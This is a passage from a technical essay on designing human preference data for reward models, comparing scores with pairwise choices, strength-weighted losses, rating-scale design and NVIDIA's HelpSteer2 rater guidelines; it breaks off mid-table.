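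The training results support that reading. The team converted the helpfulness scores into pairs, treating the higher-scored response as the winner, and trained a reward model on them. It scored 92.9 on RewardBench, while a model trained the same way on the raters' actual choices scored 93.7. The difference was larger when the team used the two sets of pairs for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the policy trained on the converted pairs scored 32.6 and the one trained on actual choices scored 40.4.

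The correlation of 0.90 probably overstates how interchangeable the formats are. NVIDIA's raters scored both responses and then compared them in the same task, so they could make their choice match their scores. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, CoMeDi workshop, 2025) separated the two tasks in time. It used 720 prompts from Anthropic's data, each with two responses, and 33 computer science students as raters. In one task, the students scored single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose one or neither, and said whether their choice was a little or much better. Two students judged each item, under instructions that deliberately left "quality" undefined.

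To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev treated each student's two scores as a choice of the higher-scored response, or of neither if the scores were equal.

| | Two students, single scores | Two students, paired choices | One student, scores against choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Same verdict, or at least one "neither" | 86% | 81% | 88% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

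Neither format produced clearly better agreement. On the original scales, weighted kappa was slightly higher for single scores (0.48) than for strength ratings (0.43). This is evidence against the common belief that people find it easier to compare responses than to score them, at least when the instructions are this open.

A student's scores and choices matched only a little better than the verdicts of two different students using the same format. The correlation between score differences and strength ratings was 0.55. NVIDIA's higher figure comes partly from averaging several raters and removing outliers, but the separate sittings probably matter too. The items on which students disagreed strongly also differed between formats, with an overlap of only 0.25. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scores and choices measure related but different things. Some of the mismatch must be ordinary inconsistency,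 though, and they did not have students repeat a task in the same format to find out how much.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared scores from 1 to 7 with choices on 500 pairs of responses. The two formats gave the same verdict on only 40.6% of pairs. In another 45.0%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% they favoured opposite responses. When both gave a winner, they agreed about two times in three. Scores produced more ties than choices did (40.8% against 30.9%), as one would expect when raters give many responses a 7.

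Some reversals were understandable. In one pair, the raters who compared the responses liked the denser one and found the other dull. The raters who scored them separately marked the dense response down because they thought it didn't do what the task asked. Seeing two answers together can draw raters' attention to the differences between them and away from whether either completes the task.

The evaluation format can also affect which trained model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. People judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When they compared responses side by side, the win rate rose by 11.2 percentage points with the choice-trained reward model and by 5.3 with the score-trained one. When they gave scores instead, the gains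 were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The choice-trained model no longer had a clear lead, though the difference was too small to show an advantage for score training. RewardBench and AlpacaEval both test comparisons, so NVIDIA's training results may favour choices for the same reason.

### Forced choices, ties and invalid pairs

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA did not let raters declare a tie, because they wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings and make raters look more closely at small differences. Some raters still wrote in their justifications that the two responses were equally good.

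If a rater sees no difference between two responses, a forced choice makes her record a preference she doesn't have. Suppose all raters are indifferent and pick "slightly better" for one side or the other at random. With three raters, all three votes agree a quarter of the time and the pair gets a label. Otherwise the average rounds to 0 and the pair is dropped. With five raters, at least three votes always agree. NVIDIA keeps the three most similar votes to remove outliers, so every such pair gets a label even though no rater had a preference. Some of the preferences between equally scored responses may have arisen this way, or from the guideline that told raters to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers.

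A tie option avoids these invented preferences, but raters use it often. They chose it in 30.9% of comparisons in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in 20% in Dsouza and Kovatchev's, and in 18% of the judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner, so Bansal and colleagues dropped the ties before training. A team that wants to know what people think should still record ties, because it is useful to learn that most users don't care. A tie option is also safer when only one rater judges each pair, because there is no second rating to offset a random choice.

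"Neither response is valid", by contrast, is for pairs where choosing the better response would be pointless. NVIDIA's example is a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the team discarded the individual votes for this option. For the later and larger *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed the whole pair if even one rater chose it.

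Either way, the remaining comparisons give a reward model no evidence that both answers were bad. Two scores of 0 would have recorded this. A team that collects only comparisons should at least count the rejected pairs, since a rising share of them shows that the model producing the responses is failing at something.

The order of the responses may also affect comparisons. NVIDIA's raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%, and most of this 5.1-point gap came from slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response raters read last made a stronger impression. The helpfulness scores favoured Response 2 by a similar amount, but raters could see both responses when they gave those scores, so order could have influenced them too. Dsouza and Kovatchev could check this better because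 they also had students score responses singly. Students preferred the first response by 43% to 37% in comparisons, and first responses also received higher scores when judged singly, which points to a real difference in quality. The simplest precaution is to randomise the order for each rater, so that any effect of position averages out.

### Whether raters repeat their strength ratings

A strength rating is useful only if raters would give roughly the same one again. Ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers.

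| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they knew what the user had wanted, but they still reversed their preference or moved to a tie about a third of the time. This makes the 60% match between scores and choices in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment seem less surprising, although ties count differently in the two figures.

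Slight preferences may be less stable, but this test is too small to show by how much. The gap between the two groups is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, and the true uncertainty is greater because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. The researchers still acted on this gap. Of the 673 judgements that favoured one response, they used only the 291 clear preferences for their reward model, discarding more than half of the usable labels. A team can avoid this loss by keeping the slight preferences and giving them less weight in training.

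### Putting strength into the loss

Let d be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and let m be the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. The plain Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d), ignores m. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tests two losses that use it:

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(d)

The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, subtracts the strength rating from the gap between the two responses' scores, so the model has to score them further apart when raters saw a greater difference. NVIDIA's scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by the strength rating, which has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data.

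In the World Cup pair, m is 2 and the untrained reward model starts at d = −0.5. The table gives the loss at that point and at two later stages, with the size of its slope in brackets. The slope determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart.

| Gap d | Plain | Margin, m = 2 | Scaled, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (wrong order) | 0.97 (0.62) | 2.58 (0.92) | 1.95 (1.24) |
| 1 (right order) | 0.31 (0.27) | 1.31 (0.73) | 0.63 (0.54) |
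| 3 (right order, wide gap) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.10 (0.09) |

The scaled loss corrects the model most strongly when it ranks two responses in the wrong order, and its effect fades quickly once the order is right. The margin loss keeps widening the reward gap even then, which Wang and colleagues argue can pull the model away from correct predictions. The margin loss also assumes that a step on the raters' scale corresponds to a fixed distance in reward, though nobody told the raters this. The scaled loss assumes only that stronger preferences deserve proportionally more weight. This weighting also offers some protection against rater errors if, as the team expects, raters make more of them on slight preferences.

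Wang and colleagues trained each version separately from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and tested it on RewardBench in 2024. Chat-Hard, one of the benchmark's four categories, requires telling a great response from a good one.

| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 | 84.2 |

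Collecting strength ratings was worthwhile only when the loss used them well. The 0.3-point difference between the scaled model and the regression model is too small to rank them, because with fewer than 3,000 test pairs each score has a sampling error of about half a point. The team also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, which makes small differences even less reliable. The team reasonably concludes that scores and comparisons work about equally well if training uses everything the raters recorded.

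Using both formats worked better than using either alone. Starting from the regression model and then training with the scaled loss raised the score to 93.7. The reverse order gave only 92.2, probably because Bradley-Terry scores range far outside the 0 to 4 scale that regression has to predict.

These figures are dated, since the best reward models exceeded 95% on RewardBench by 2025. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes the benchmark as saturated. It also notes that the benchmark's correct mathematical answers have a telltale format, so a model can score well on those questions without judging the mathematics.

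Any loss that uses strength also depends on how raters interpret the scale. Wang and colleagues found that one vendor's labels in the HelpSteer3 data clustered around "better" in either direction, while labels from another vendor, whose raters judged the multilingual prompts, clustered around zero. The vendors may have trained their raters differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, with smaller differences between responses. If the cause was training, the scaled loss would give the first vendor's labels more weight for no good reason. The guidelines should therefore define "slightly better", "better" and "much better" by the kind of fault that separates the responses, and the team should compare the distribution of labels between vendors before training on strength.

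### How many points, which labels and whether to have a midpoint

Survey researchers have studied rating scales for decades, mostly with questions about attitudes and health. Their respondents describe themselves rather than judge someone else's text, so the results apply only loosely to rating model responses.

*Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree–Disagree Scales* (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2014) found that five answer categories gave better data than seven or eleven. In its four multitrait-multimethod experiments, people answered several questions in several formats, which let the researchers separate differences of opinion from effects of the format. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire among adults* found that people in South Africa, Australia and New Zealand could not reliably distinguish all seven of the questionnaire's points, and recommended five or six.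 It also cites advice from Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert that five points may suit the general public, and seven may suit people with strong verbal skills or experience with questionnaires. Trained raters are closer to the experienced group.

Very short scales lose information. According to *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*, several studies of patient questionnaires found five-point scales more informative than three-point scales. The review also describes an analysis of a large set of health questions in which four to six options worked best. When a question had more than six, the analysts typically had to merge some of them.

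Adding points to a scale can make scores look more reliable than they are, because some people consistently use the ends of a scale and others consistently avoid them. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites a study by Chang in which a six-point scale contained a larger share of variation from these habits than a four-point one. *QLiS*, a paper on a quality-of-life questionnaire, notes that the six-point scale in Chang's study also predicted an outside criterion no better. In reward modelling, a regression model would learn a rater's habit of giving 4s as if it were a fact about the responses.

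*Response Options*, a set of notes on survey design, cites Krosnick and Berent (1993) and Weng (2004) for the finding that rating scales work better when every point is labelled, not just the ends. Without a description of a 2, each rater has to decide what separates it from a 1 or a 3. Labelling every point also limits how long a scale can be. *A randomised comparison of a four- and a five-point scale version*, a study of a health questionnaire, suggests that seven-point scales are uncommon partly because it is hard to find suitable adjectives for all seven points. If a team can't describe the difference between two neighbouring points, it should probably merge them.

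Whether to include a midpoint is more disputed. A midpoint lets undecided people answer honestly, but it may also tempt them to stop thinking, as *QLiS* points out. A review by Cox, summarised in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, recommends an odd number of options if a neutral position makes sense.

That condition applies differently to the two kinds of scale used for preference data. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, a 2 means middling quality. Many responses really are middling, and removing the 2 would force raters to misreport them. On a comparison scale, the midpoint is a tie, so the decision to include it depends on whether the team needs a winner for training or an accurate record of indifference. NVIDIA's formats are consistent with most of this research. They use five points for scores and six ordered options without a midpoint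 for comparisons, each with a label.

### Matching the format to the purpose

No single study has tested all of these pairings, so the table combines the experimental results with judgement.

| Purpose | Format | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only responses above a fixed quality | One score per response, with about five points | Describe every point, and keep the middle one |
| Train a reward model to rank responses, with several raters per pair | Forced choice with strength, and a "neither is valid" option | Use a loss that weights by strength, and check how each vendor's raters use the scale |
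| Train a reward model to rank responses, with one rater per pair | Choice with a tie option | Leave ties out of training, since no other vote can correct a random choice |
| Get the most from a small set of responses | Scores and strength ratings for the same pairs | Train on the scores first, then on the comparisons |
| Learn what users prefer | Choice with strength and a tie option | Report the ties, and ask some users again after a few days |
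| Find prompts on which every response fails | Scores, or comparisons with "neither is valid" | Count the rejected pairs before removing them |
| Decide which of two trained models is better | Scores and comparisons from separate sittings | Be cautious if the winner depends on the format |

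## Writing the description of each level on a scale

A team that asks raters for scores has to describe what earns each score. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues published the guidelines that NVIDIA's raters followed, which describe every point on five scales from 0 to 4. Raters also marked whether each response passed or failed on safety, but the reward model learned only the five scores.

### Helpfulness and correctness

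A higher score for helpfulness or correctness always means a better response. The table paraphrases NVIDIA's descriptions. A hallucination is something a model makes up and presents as fact.

| Score | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Does everything the user was after | Nothing necessary is missing, and nothing is false or misleading |
| 3 | Does most of what the user was after, with some room for improvement | Mostly accurate, with a little information missing but nothing misleading or hallucinated |
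| 2 | Helps in part but misses the user's overall goal in some way | Mixes correct and incorrect information; may omit details, mislead or contain minor hallucinations |
| 1 | Misses most of what the user wanted but is still of some small use | Mostly wrong or incomplete, perhaps with several false, misleading or irrelevant statements |
| 0 | Of no use, because it misses the point of the request | Entirely wrong or irrelevant, or attempts the wrong task or none |

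The helpfulness scale has one fairly clear boundary, between 3 and 2, where the rater asks whether the response misses the user's overall goal. A 3 differs from a 4 only in having some room for improvement, which a strict rater can find in almost any response and a generous one may rarely look for. The difference between a 2 and a 1 is also a matter of degree, and raters have no standard for judging it.

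NVIDIA's scored examples fill some of these gaps. In one, a user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, with a plus sign before each item. The response uses hyphens instead and breaks off in the middle of a drug's name, but it gets a 3 for both helpfulness and correctness. A rater can infer that ignoring the requested format and stopping early lower the score by about one point, which she could not have learned from the level descriptions alone.

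Another response to the same request blames eczema on a tainted body and soul and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. NVIDIA gave it a 0 for correctness but a 1 for helpfulness, which is supposed to mean that the response is still slightly usable, though it is hard to see how. When an example doesn't fit its level, raters have to guess whether to follow the example or the level's description.

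### How one clause sets a priority

The correctness levels rank truth above completeness. Suppose a user asks for the capitals of the five Nordic countries. Response A names all five but wrongly adds that Helsinki became Finland's capital in 1912 instead of 1812. Response B names four capitals correctly and leaves out Reykjavik. Response A gets a 2 for its minor error, because a 3 allows no false information. Response B gets a 3 because, although a little information is missing, everything in it is true.

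Many users would prefer Response A because it gives all the capitals they asked for. NVIDIA's order is still defensible, because a user can easily notice that Iceland is missing but has no reason to doubt the wrong date and may repeat it to others. A team that cared more about completeness could reverse the two scores by describing a 3 as complete with at most one minor error, and a 2 as accurate with something missing. Both versions are clear enough that raters could probably apply either consistently, but a reward model trained on the scores would learn to prefer Response B under NVIDIA's version and Response A under the other.

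NVIDIA's correctness descriptions also include a sentence about how well the response carries out the task, which can suggest a different score. Response A completes the task, as a 4 requires, but its wrong date fits a 2. The guidelines don't specify which sentence takes priority. Most raters would probably follow the ban on false information, because it is absolute, while the wording about tasks is a matter of degree ("mostly successfully", "moderate success"). A rater could also reasonably give Response A a 3 as a compromise.

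Some responses fit no level well. If an answer contains only true statements but omits half of what the user asked for, it is too incomplete for a 3, and it doesn't fit a 2, which is for a mix of correct and incorrect information. That leaves a 1, for responses that are mostly wrong or incomplete. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the first version of the dataset, includes an example. A user asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response only repeats the passage's opening sentence. The sentence is accurate, but the response gets a 1 for correctness, the same score as a response with several hallucinations. A reward model trained on that score gets no information about whether the response was false or just too short.

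### Scales without a good end

NVIDIA's scales for complexity and verbosity place a response between two extremes without treating either as better.

| Score | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Expert: the technical language of a doctor or lawyer, which some readers may not understand at all | Particularly long for what the user asked, whether through repetition or useful detail |
| 3 | Advanced: a student of the subject could have written it, but an average adult could not | On the long side, though it could be longer still |
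| 2 | Intermediate: people who finished high school can probably understand it | Neither long nor short for the request |
| 1 | Simple: readers may need some elementary or middle schooling | On the short side, though it could be cut further |
| 0 | Basic: children can understand it | As short as it can be, even if it is wrong |

With such a scale, raters describe the response and the developer decides later how much length or technical language to reward. The developer can change that decision without collecting new labels, which isn't possible if raters based their scores partly on their own view of the ideal length.

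One of NVIDIA's examples shows the difference between describing a response and judging it. The prompt gives a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains religious comments. One response is "No" and the other is an eight-word sentence. Both get a 4 for correctness. "No" gets a 0 for verbosity and a 4 for helpfulness, while the sentence gets a 2 for verbosity and a 3 for helpfulness. The response with the lowest verbosity score is more helpful because this user wanted one word.

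Raters may still treat a 0 for verbosity as a bad mark, since a 0 is bad on the other scales. NVIDIA seems to have tried to prevent this when it revised the guidelines. The first version defined a 0 as the shortest possible response, with nothing the user hadn't asked for. *HelpSteer2* added that this holds even if the response is incorrect or misleading, and clarified that a long list usually counts as verbose even when each item is short. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness scores fell from 0.26 in the first dataset to 0.06 in the second, but the prompts and the models that wrote the responses had also changed, so the new wording may explain little of the drop.

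NVIDIA's verbosity scale still has some loaded words, with "crisp" at the short end and "rambling" near the long end. A rater who likes a long answer may therefore hesitate to give it a 4. Neutral wording would describe only how much text the response contains compared with what the request needs.

The complexity scale has a different problem. Its lower levels depend on who could understand the response, while its two highest levels also depend on who could have written it. Suppose a doctor explains vaccination in words that a ten-year-old can follow. Judged by who could understand it, the explanation is a 0 or a 1. But the description of a 4 begins with the condition that an expert could have written the response, which is true of this response and nearly every other. The rest of the description, about technical vocabulary, makes the intention clear enough, but the scale would be easier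 to apply if every level named the least educated reader who could follow the text.

### Two contradictions in the HelpSteer2 guidelines

The guidelines introduce each axis in an overview and then describe its levels in detail. In two places the overview and the detailed version don't match.

Under correctness, raters could tick boxes for specific faults. In the overview, one box is for a response that "fails to address a false premise or mistake in the prompt". The detailed version labels the box in the same position "Instruction is based on a false premise", which describes the prompt rather than the response.

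Suppose a user asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, when he won it mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect. One response corrects the mistake, and another invents a reason.

| Response | Box in the overview | Box in the detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake | Leave empty | Tick |
| Invents a reason | Tick | Tick |

Under the detailed wording, the better response gets the same mark as the worse one. If some raters follow the overview and others the detailed version, a tick can mean either of two things. The reward model was trained on the five scores rather than the boxes, so this inconsistency probably did little harm. It could still have affected the scores if raters took a point off for every tick.

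The other contradiction is about repetition. In the overview, a coherent response doesn't contain redundant or repeated information, and raters have a box to tick for repetitions, but none of the five coherence levels mentions repetition. A 4 requires clear writing, a logical flow and no contradictions. A response that gives the same clear advice twice therefore gets a 4 from a rater who checks the levels, but a 3 or less from one who remembers the overview. The verbosity scale mentions repetition as one possible cause of a long response, so a third rater might conclude that repetition should affect only the verbosity rating.

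The coherence levels in the first HelpSteer guidelines have the same gap, so the gap remained after a revision in which the team added boxes and reworded other parts. Raters initially agreed less about coherence than about any other axis. Repetition may have contributed, and so may the high quality of the responses, since most were coherent and their scores varied little. Wang and colleagues mention another cause, which was uncertainty about whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. The level descriptions didn't settle this, and the team worked it out with their vendor during the project.

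An editor would have caught both contradictions by listing, for each axis, every fault named anywhere in the instructions and marking which level it leads to. Any fault with no level, or with two, needs to be assigned a single level before rating starts.

### Behaviourally anchored rating scales

Psychologists who study how managers rate employees faced the same problem decades earlier. On a scale from "poor" to "excellent", each manager has to decide what excellent work looks like. In 1963, P. C. Smith and L. M. Kendall proposed attaching specific examples of behaviour, called anchors, to points on the scale. This kind of scale is called a behaviourally anchored rating scale or behavioural expectation scale.

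Developers usually build such a scale in four steps:

1. People who know the job describe incidents in which somebody did something especially effective or ineffective.
2. The developers group these incidents under a few aspects of performance, which correspond to axes.
3. A new group of people, who haven't seen the grouping, assigns each incident to an aspect. The developers drop incidents that this group places differently from the original grouping or can't agree on. This step is called retranslation, after the practice of checking a translation by translating it back.
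4. Judges rate how good or bad each remaining incident is. The developers keep the incidents on which the judges agree and place each one on the scale at its average rating.

For preference data, the incidents would be real model responses. Suppose a team wants anchors for a clarity scale from 0 to 4, and five experienced raters score two candidate responses. The first response gets 3, 3, 3, 4 and 3, with an average of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The second gets 1, 4, 2, 4 and 3, with an average of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Both averages are close to 3, but the team should use only the first response as an anchor for a 3, because its scores are consistent. Asking the raters why they disagreed about the second may reveal a boundary between levels that the descriptions leave unclear.

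The method takes a lot of work. In *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales for Evaluating Structured Interview*, Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce that work by collecting incidents online. They asked 68 people to answer 12 job interview questions about social skills and found the answers good enough to build scales from. A team that trains language models has an easier task because its models can produce any number of responses.

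The evidence that anchors improve ratings is mixed. Kell and colleagues note that in structured interviews, anchored scales are associated with more reliable ratings, less bias and better predictions. But Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, cites reviews of employee ratings, including Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis (1975) and Landy and Farr (1980), which concluded that changing a scale's format had not been particularly useful for improving ratings.

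*A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* compared a Smith and Kendall scale with a simpler scale with numbers. Raters agreed slightly more and were slightly more confident with the Smith and Kendall scale, but they were less lenient and better at telling good performers from weak ones with the simpler scale. The researchers had taken the Smith and Kendall scale from another workplace. They concluded that such scales may work less well in a new workplace, because the new raters had no part in writing them and some anchors may not fit. A team that copies NVIDIA's descriptions and examples for a coding assistant takes the same risk.

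The results of these comparisons are hard to combine. Saal and Downey (1980) reviewed research on the quality of ratings and found that researchers defined and measured errors such as leniency inconsistently. *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems* adds that students rated their teachers in many of the comparisons, and managers rated their staff in only a handful of sound ones. None of this research concerned model responses, which raters can read again before they decide.

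Anchors can also distort ratings. *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* reports an experiment in which 180 people watched recorded lectures and rated them. The rating scales included examples of good or bad behaviour that occurred in the lectures but was not typical of them. Ratings moved towards these examples. The effect was about the same whether people read the scale before or after watching, which suggests that the examples changed what people remembered rather than what they noticed. Raters who can reread a response should be less affected, but a rater who recognises a phrase from an example may still give that example's score without considering the rest of the response.

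Training may matter more than the layout of the scale. Pulakos had 144 students rate videotaped managers, each talking with a problem employee. Some students used anchored scales to judge how effective the manager was, and others counted how often the manager did certain things. Before rating, each student had an hour and a half of training in judging effectiveness, training in observing and counting, or an unrelated exercise. In the training on judging, students went through examples of behaviour at different levels, then made practice ratings and got feedback.

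Among students with anchored scales, those trained in judging were the most accurate, followed by those trained in counting and then those without training. Among students who counted behaviours, only training in counting helped. Raters also agreed more when their training matched their scale. So a team shouldn't expect much from adding examples to a document that raters read once. It should have raters score the examples and then explain the correct scores to them. The study used short videos and student raters, so the size of the benefit may differ for professional raters and long texts.

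Teams can also safely replace their examples. In *Behavioral expectations*, Zedeck, Jacobs and Kafry built two versions of an anchored scale with different examples. When 95 students used them to rate instructors, the averages and spread of the scores were generally equivalent. A team can therefore keep a spare set of examples for retraining raters who have memorised the originals, provided it builds both sets the same way.

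### Rules for wording the levels

Each level should describe only one quality. NVIDIA's correctness levels combine truth, completeness and success at the task, so a response can meet part of one level and part of another. If a team can't separate these qualities, it should state which one decides the score when they fit different levels. Naming what raters should ignore also helps, as when NVIDIA told its raters that a wrong answer can still be succinct.

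The description of a level should refer to evidence that a rater can find in the response or look up. A 3 for coherence allows one or two places where the wording is confusing, and two raters can compare the places they found. The description of a 3 for helpfulness doesn't give raters anything specific to compare. NVIDIA also asked raters how confident they were in their correctness scores. The lowest option is for raters who couldn't verify key information, while "somewhat confident" describes only a feeling.

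A rule based on observable evidence isn't always sensible, though. NVIDIA's safety check fails any response that contains a curse word, even if the response only quotes a swearing character from a novel.

Describing the boundary between neighbouring levels matters more than describing a typical case, because raters seldom hesitate over typical cases. The verbosity scale has a clear boundary for short responses. A response is a 1 if a rater can remove words without losing the point, and a 0 otherwise. For every pair of neighbouring levels, the writer should be able to complete a sentence like "It is a 2 rather than a 3 if ...". If the only possible ending is "it is a bit worse", the description doesn't yet contain a boundary.

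Words such as "mostly", "somewhat" and "a little" need a number or a condition beside them. In coherence, a 3 is labeled "mostly coherent and clear" and a 2 "a little unclear", but many people would use either phrase for the same text. Under the labels, a 3 is described as having one or two confusing places and a 2 as having inconsistencies, contradictions or sections that are hard to follow, but a rater who reads only the labels misses this difference.

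Each boundary between levels should have an example, preferably two responses that differ in one respect and fall on opposite sides. Raters learn little from seeing a perfect and a terrible response, since they would have recognised both anyway. Each example needs a sentence explaining what decided the score, or raters may copy the wrong feature. Examples on several topics make raters less likely to match responses to them by subject or phrasing.

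These rules are based on faults found in published guidelines and on research on rating employees. No experiment has trained reward models on the same responses rated using well-worded and badly worded level descriptions, so nobody knows how much each rule improves the final model.

### Illustration: a scale for expressing uncertainty

The two scales below are invented for illustration, and nobody has tested them with raters. They apply the rules to a quality that has already caused trouble, since InstructGPT's over-hedging may have come partly from an instruction to reward humility. A first draft might look like this:

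| Score | Expresses uncertainty appropriately |
|---|---|
| 4 | Expresses uncertainty very appropriately |
| 3 | Mostly expresses uncertainty appropriately |
| 2 | Expresses uncertainty somewhat appropriately |
| 1 | Mostly does not express uncertainty appropriately |
| 0 | Does not express uncertainty appropriately at all |

Suppose a user asks who won the men's football World Cup in 2022 and who will win the next one. The model replies, "I think Argentina may have won in 2022, but I'm not certain. Nobody can know who will win the next one."

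Anna gives the reply a 3. She thinks the difficult part of the question is the future tournament, and the reply was honest about it. Ben gives it a 1, because Argentina's victory is well known and there was no reason to doubt it. Both scores follow from reasonable readings of the draft. The average is 2, or "somewhat appropriately", and a regression model would learn to predict that number even though neither rater chose it. The average also wouldn't show that the reply handled one half of the question well and the other half badly.

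To rewrite the scale, the team has to decide what "appropriately" means. It could give raters these definitions:

- The main answer is whatever responds directly to the user's question. Everything else is a side remark.
- A point is settled if a reliable source gives the answer, and open if no source can. Look it up if you aren't sure.
- A mismatch is a hedge on a settled point or a flat statement on an open one.
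- Don't consider whether a statement is true. The correctness score covers that.

The levels then follow from where the mismatches are. The examples all answer the World Cup question.

| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No mismatches | "Argentina won in 2022. Nobody can know who will win the next one." |
| 2 | Mismatches only in side remarks | "Argentina won in 2022, possibly in Qatar. Nobody can know who will win the next one." |
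| 1 | Mismatches on some points of the main answer, but not all | "Argentina may have won in 2022. Nobody can know who will win the next one." |
| 0 | Mismatches on every point of the main answer | "Argentina may have won in 2022. Brazil will win the next one." |

The examples for a 2 and a 1 each add one hedge to the example for a 3, and the example for a 0 combines the hedge from the example for a 1 with a flat prediction. Anna and Ben should now both give the model's reply a 1, because it hedges a settled point and correctly treats the other as open. If they still disagree, it will probably be over whether a point is settled, which they can check.

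The new scale has four levels. A fifth would have required counting mismatches more finely or adding another quality, such as whether the response explains why the answer is unknown. Some questions use even fewer. If the user asks only who will win the next World Cup, the main answer has one point, so a 1 is impossible. The confident answer gets a 0, and the uncertain one gets a 3 if its remarks about the favourites are sound.

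The rewrite also treats a needless hedge as exactly as bad as false confidence, a value judgement that the draft had hidden. For a medical assistant, a team might consider false confidence much worse, and would then need to reorder the levels or use two separate scales. Because raters are told to ignore truth, the false answer "France won in 2022" gets full marks for stating a settled point without hedging. Raters will find this strange unless the instructions include it as an example.

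The team could also tell raters that when the odds are known, they should accept any wording that roughly conveys the odds in the best available source. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of rain, "it will probably rain" is right, "it will rain" is too certain, and "nobody can know" is too vague. Under the same rule, in the example of the cannonball and the pumpkin, "It will almost certainly explode" gets a 3, and a reply that the outcome can't be predicted gets a 0.

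## Writing priority orders, tie-breaks and rules for hard cases

Level descriptions help raters score one quality at a time, but raters also need to know which response to prefer when each is better in a different way. A priority order settles this by ranking the qualities. Developers seldom publish one. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. All the developers aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely specified which aim should take priority when two conflict. Some may have unpublished rules.

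### NVIDIA's priority order

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues ranked four criteria and told raters to favour the higher one in any trade-off.

| Rank | Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction following | Every request in the prompt, including implied ones, with the core request counting most; any format the user asked for |
| 2 | Correctness | Accuracy, which raters should check online if unsure; completeness; pushing back on a false premise; expressing uncertainty when a question has no definite answer |
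| 3 | Formatting | Helpful layout that the user didn't ask for, such as splitting an itinerary by day |
| 4 | Clarity | Good explanations and writing, without unnecessary or irrelevant text |

The boundary between the top two criteria is unclear. Suppose a user asks for a table of the Nordic capitals. One response is a table that gives Bergen as the capital of Norway, and the other is a plain list with every capital right. NVIDIA counts a requested format as an instruction, so a literal reader would prefer the table despite the error. A more sensible reader would argue that the core request is to name the capitals, which the table fails to do correctly. The guidelines allow both readings, but they could rule out the first by stating that a wrong answer to the main question does not follow the instruction.

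The rule about false premises has a similar problem. NVIDIA wants raters to prefer a response that corrects the premise, but it put that rule under correctness, where a difference in instruction following can override it. If a user asks for 100 words on why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, a response that invents a reason in exactly 100 words follows the instruction, while a one-sentence correction doesn't. The guidelines should state that correcting a false premise counts as following the instruction.

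Raters also need to know when an output should reject a question's premise and when it should admit uncertainty. OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT give the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The output should reject the premise, because she never did, rather than reply that this is "not totally clear".

A rule like this affects the labels only if some prompts trigger it. When someone asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Its developers suspected that few of their training prompts contained false premises. So a team that writes a rule for a hard case also has to collect prompts that the rule applies to.

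NVIDIA's raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two responses that are otherwise equal. Length can also affect ratings before this tie-break, because the clarity criterion penalises unnecessary text. Slight preferences made up about a third of NVIDIA's final labels (18.5% for Response 2 and 14.8% for Response 1), so the tie-break alone can't have decided more than that. These figures don't show whether it made the trained model's answers shorter.

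### When formatting weighs as much as truth

NVIDIA's definitions of preference strength don't keep to its priority order.

| Strength | Differences in presentation | Differences in truth or instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (1) | Minor differences in clarity or formatting | None |
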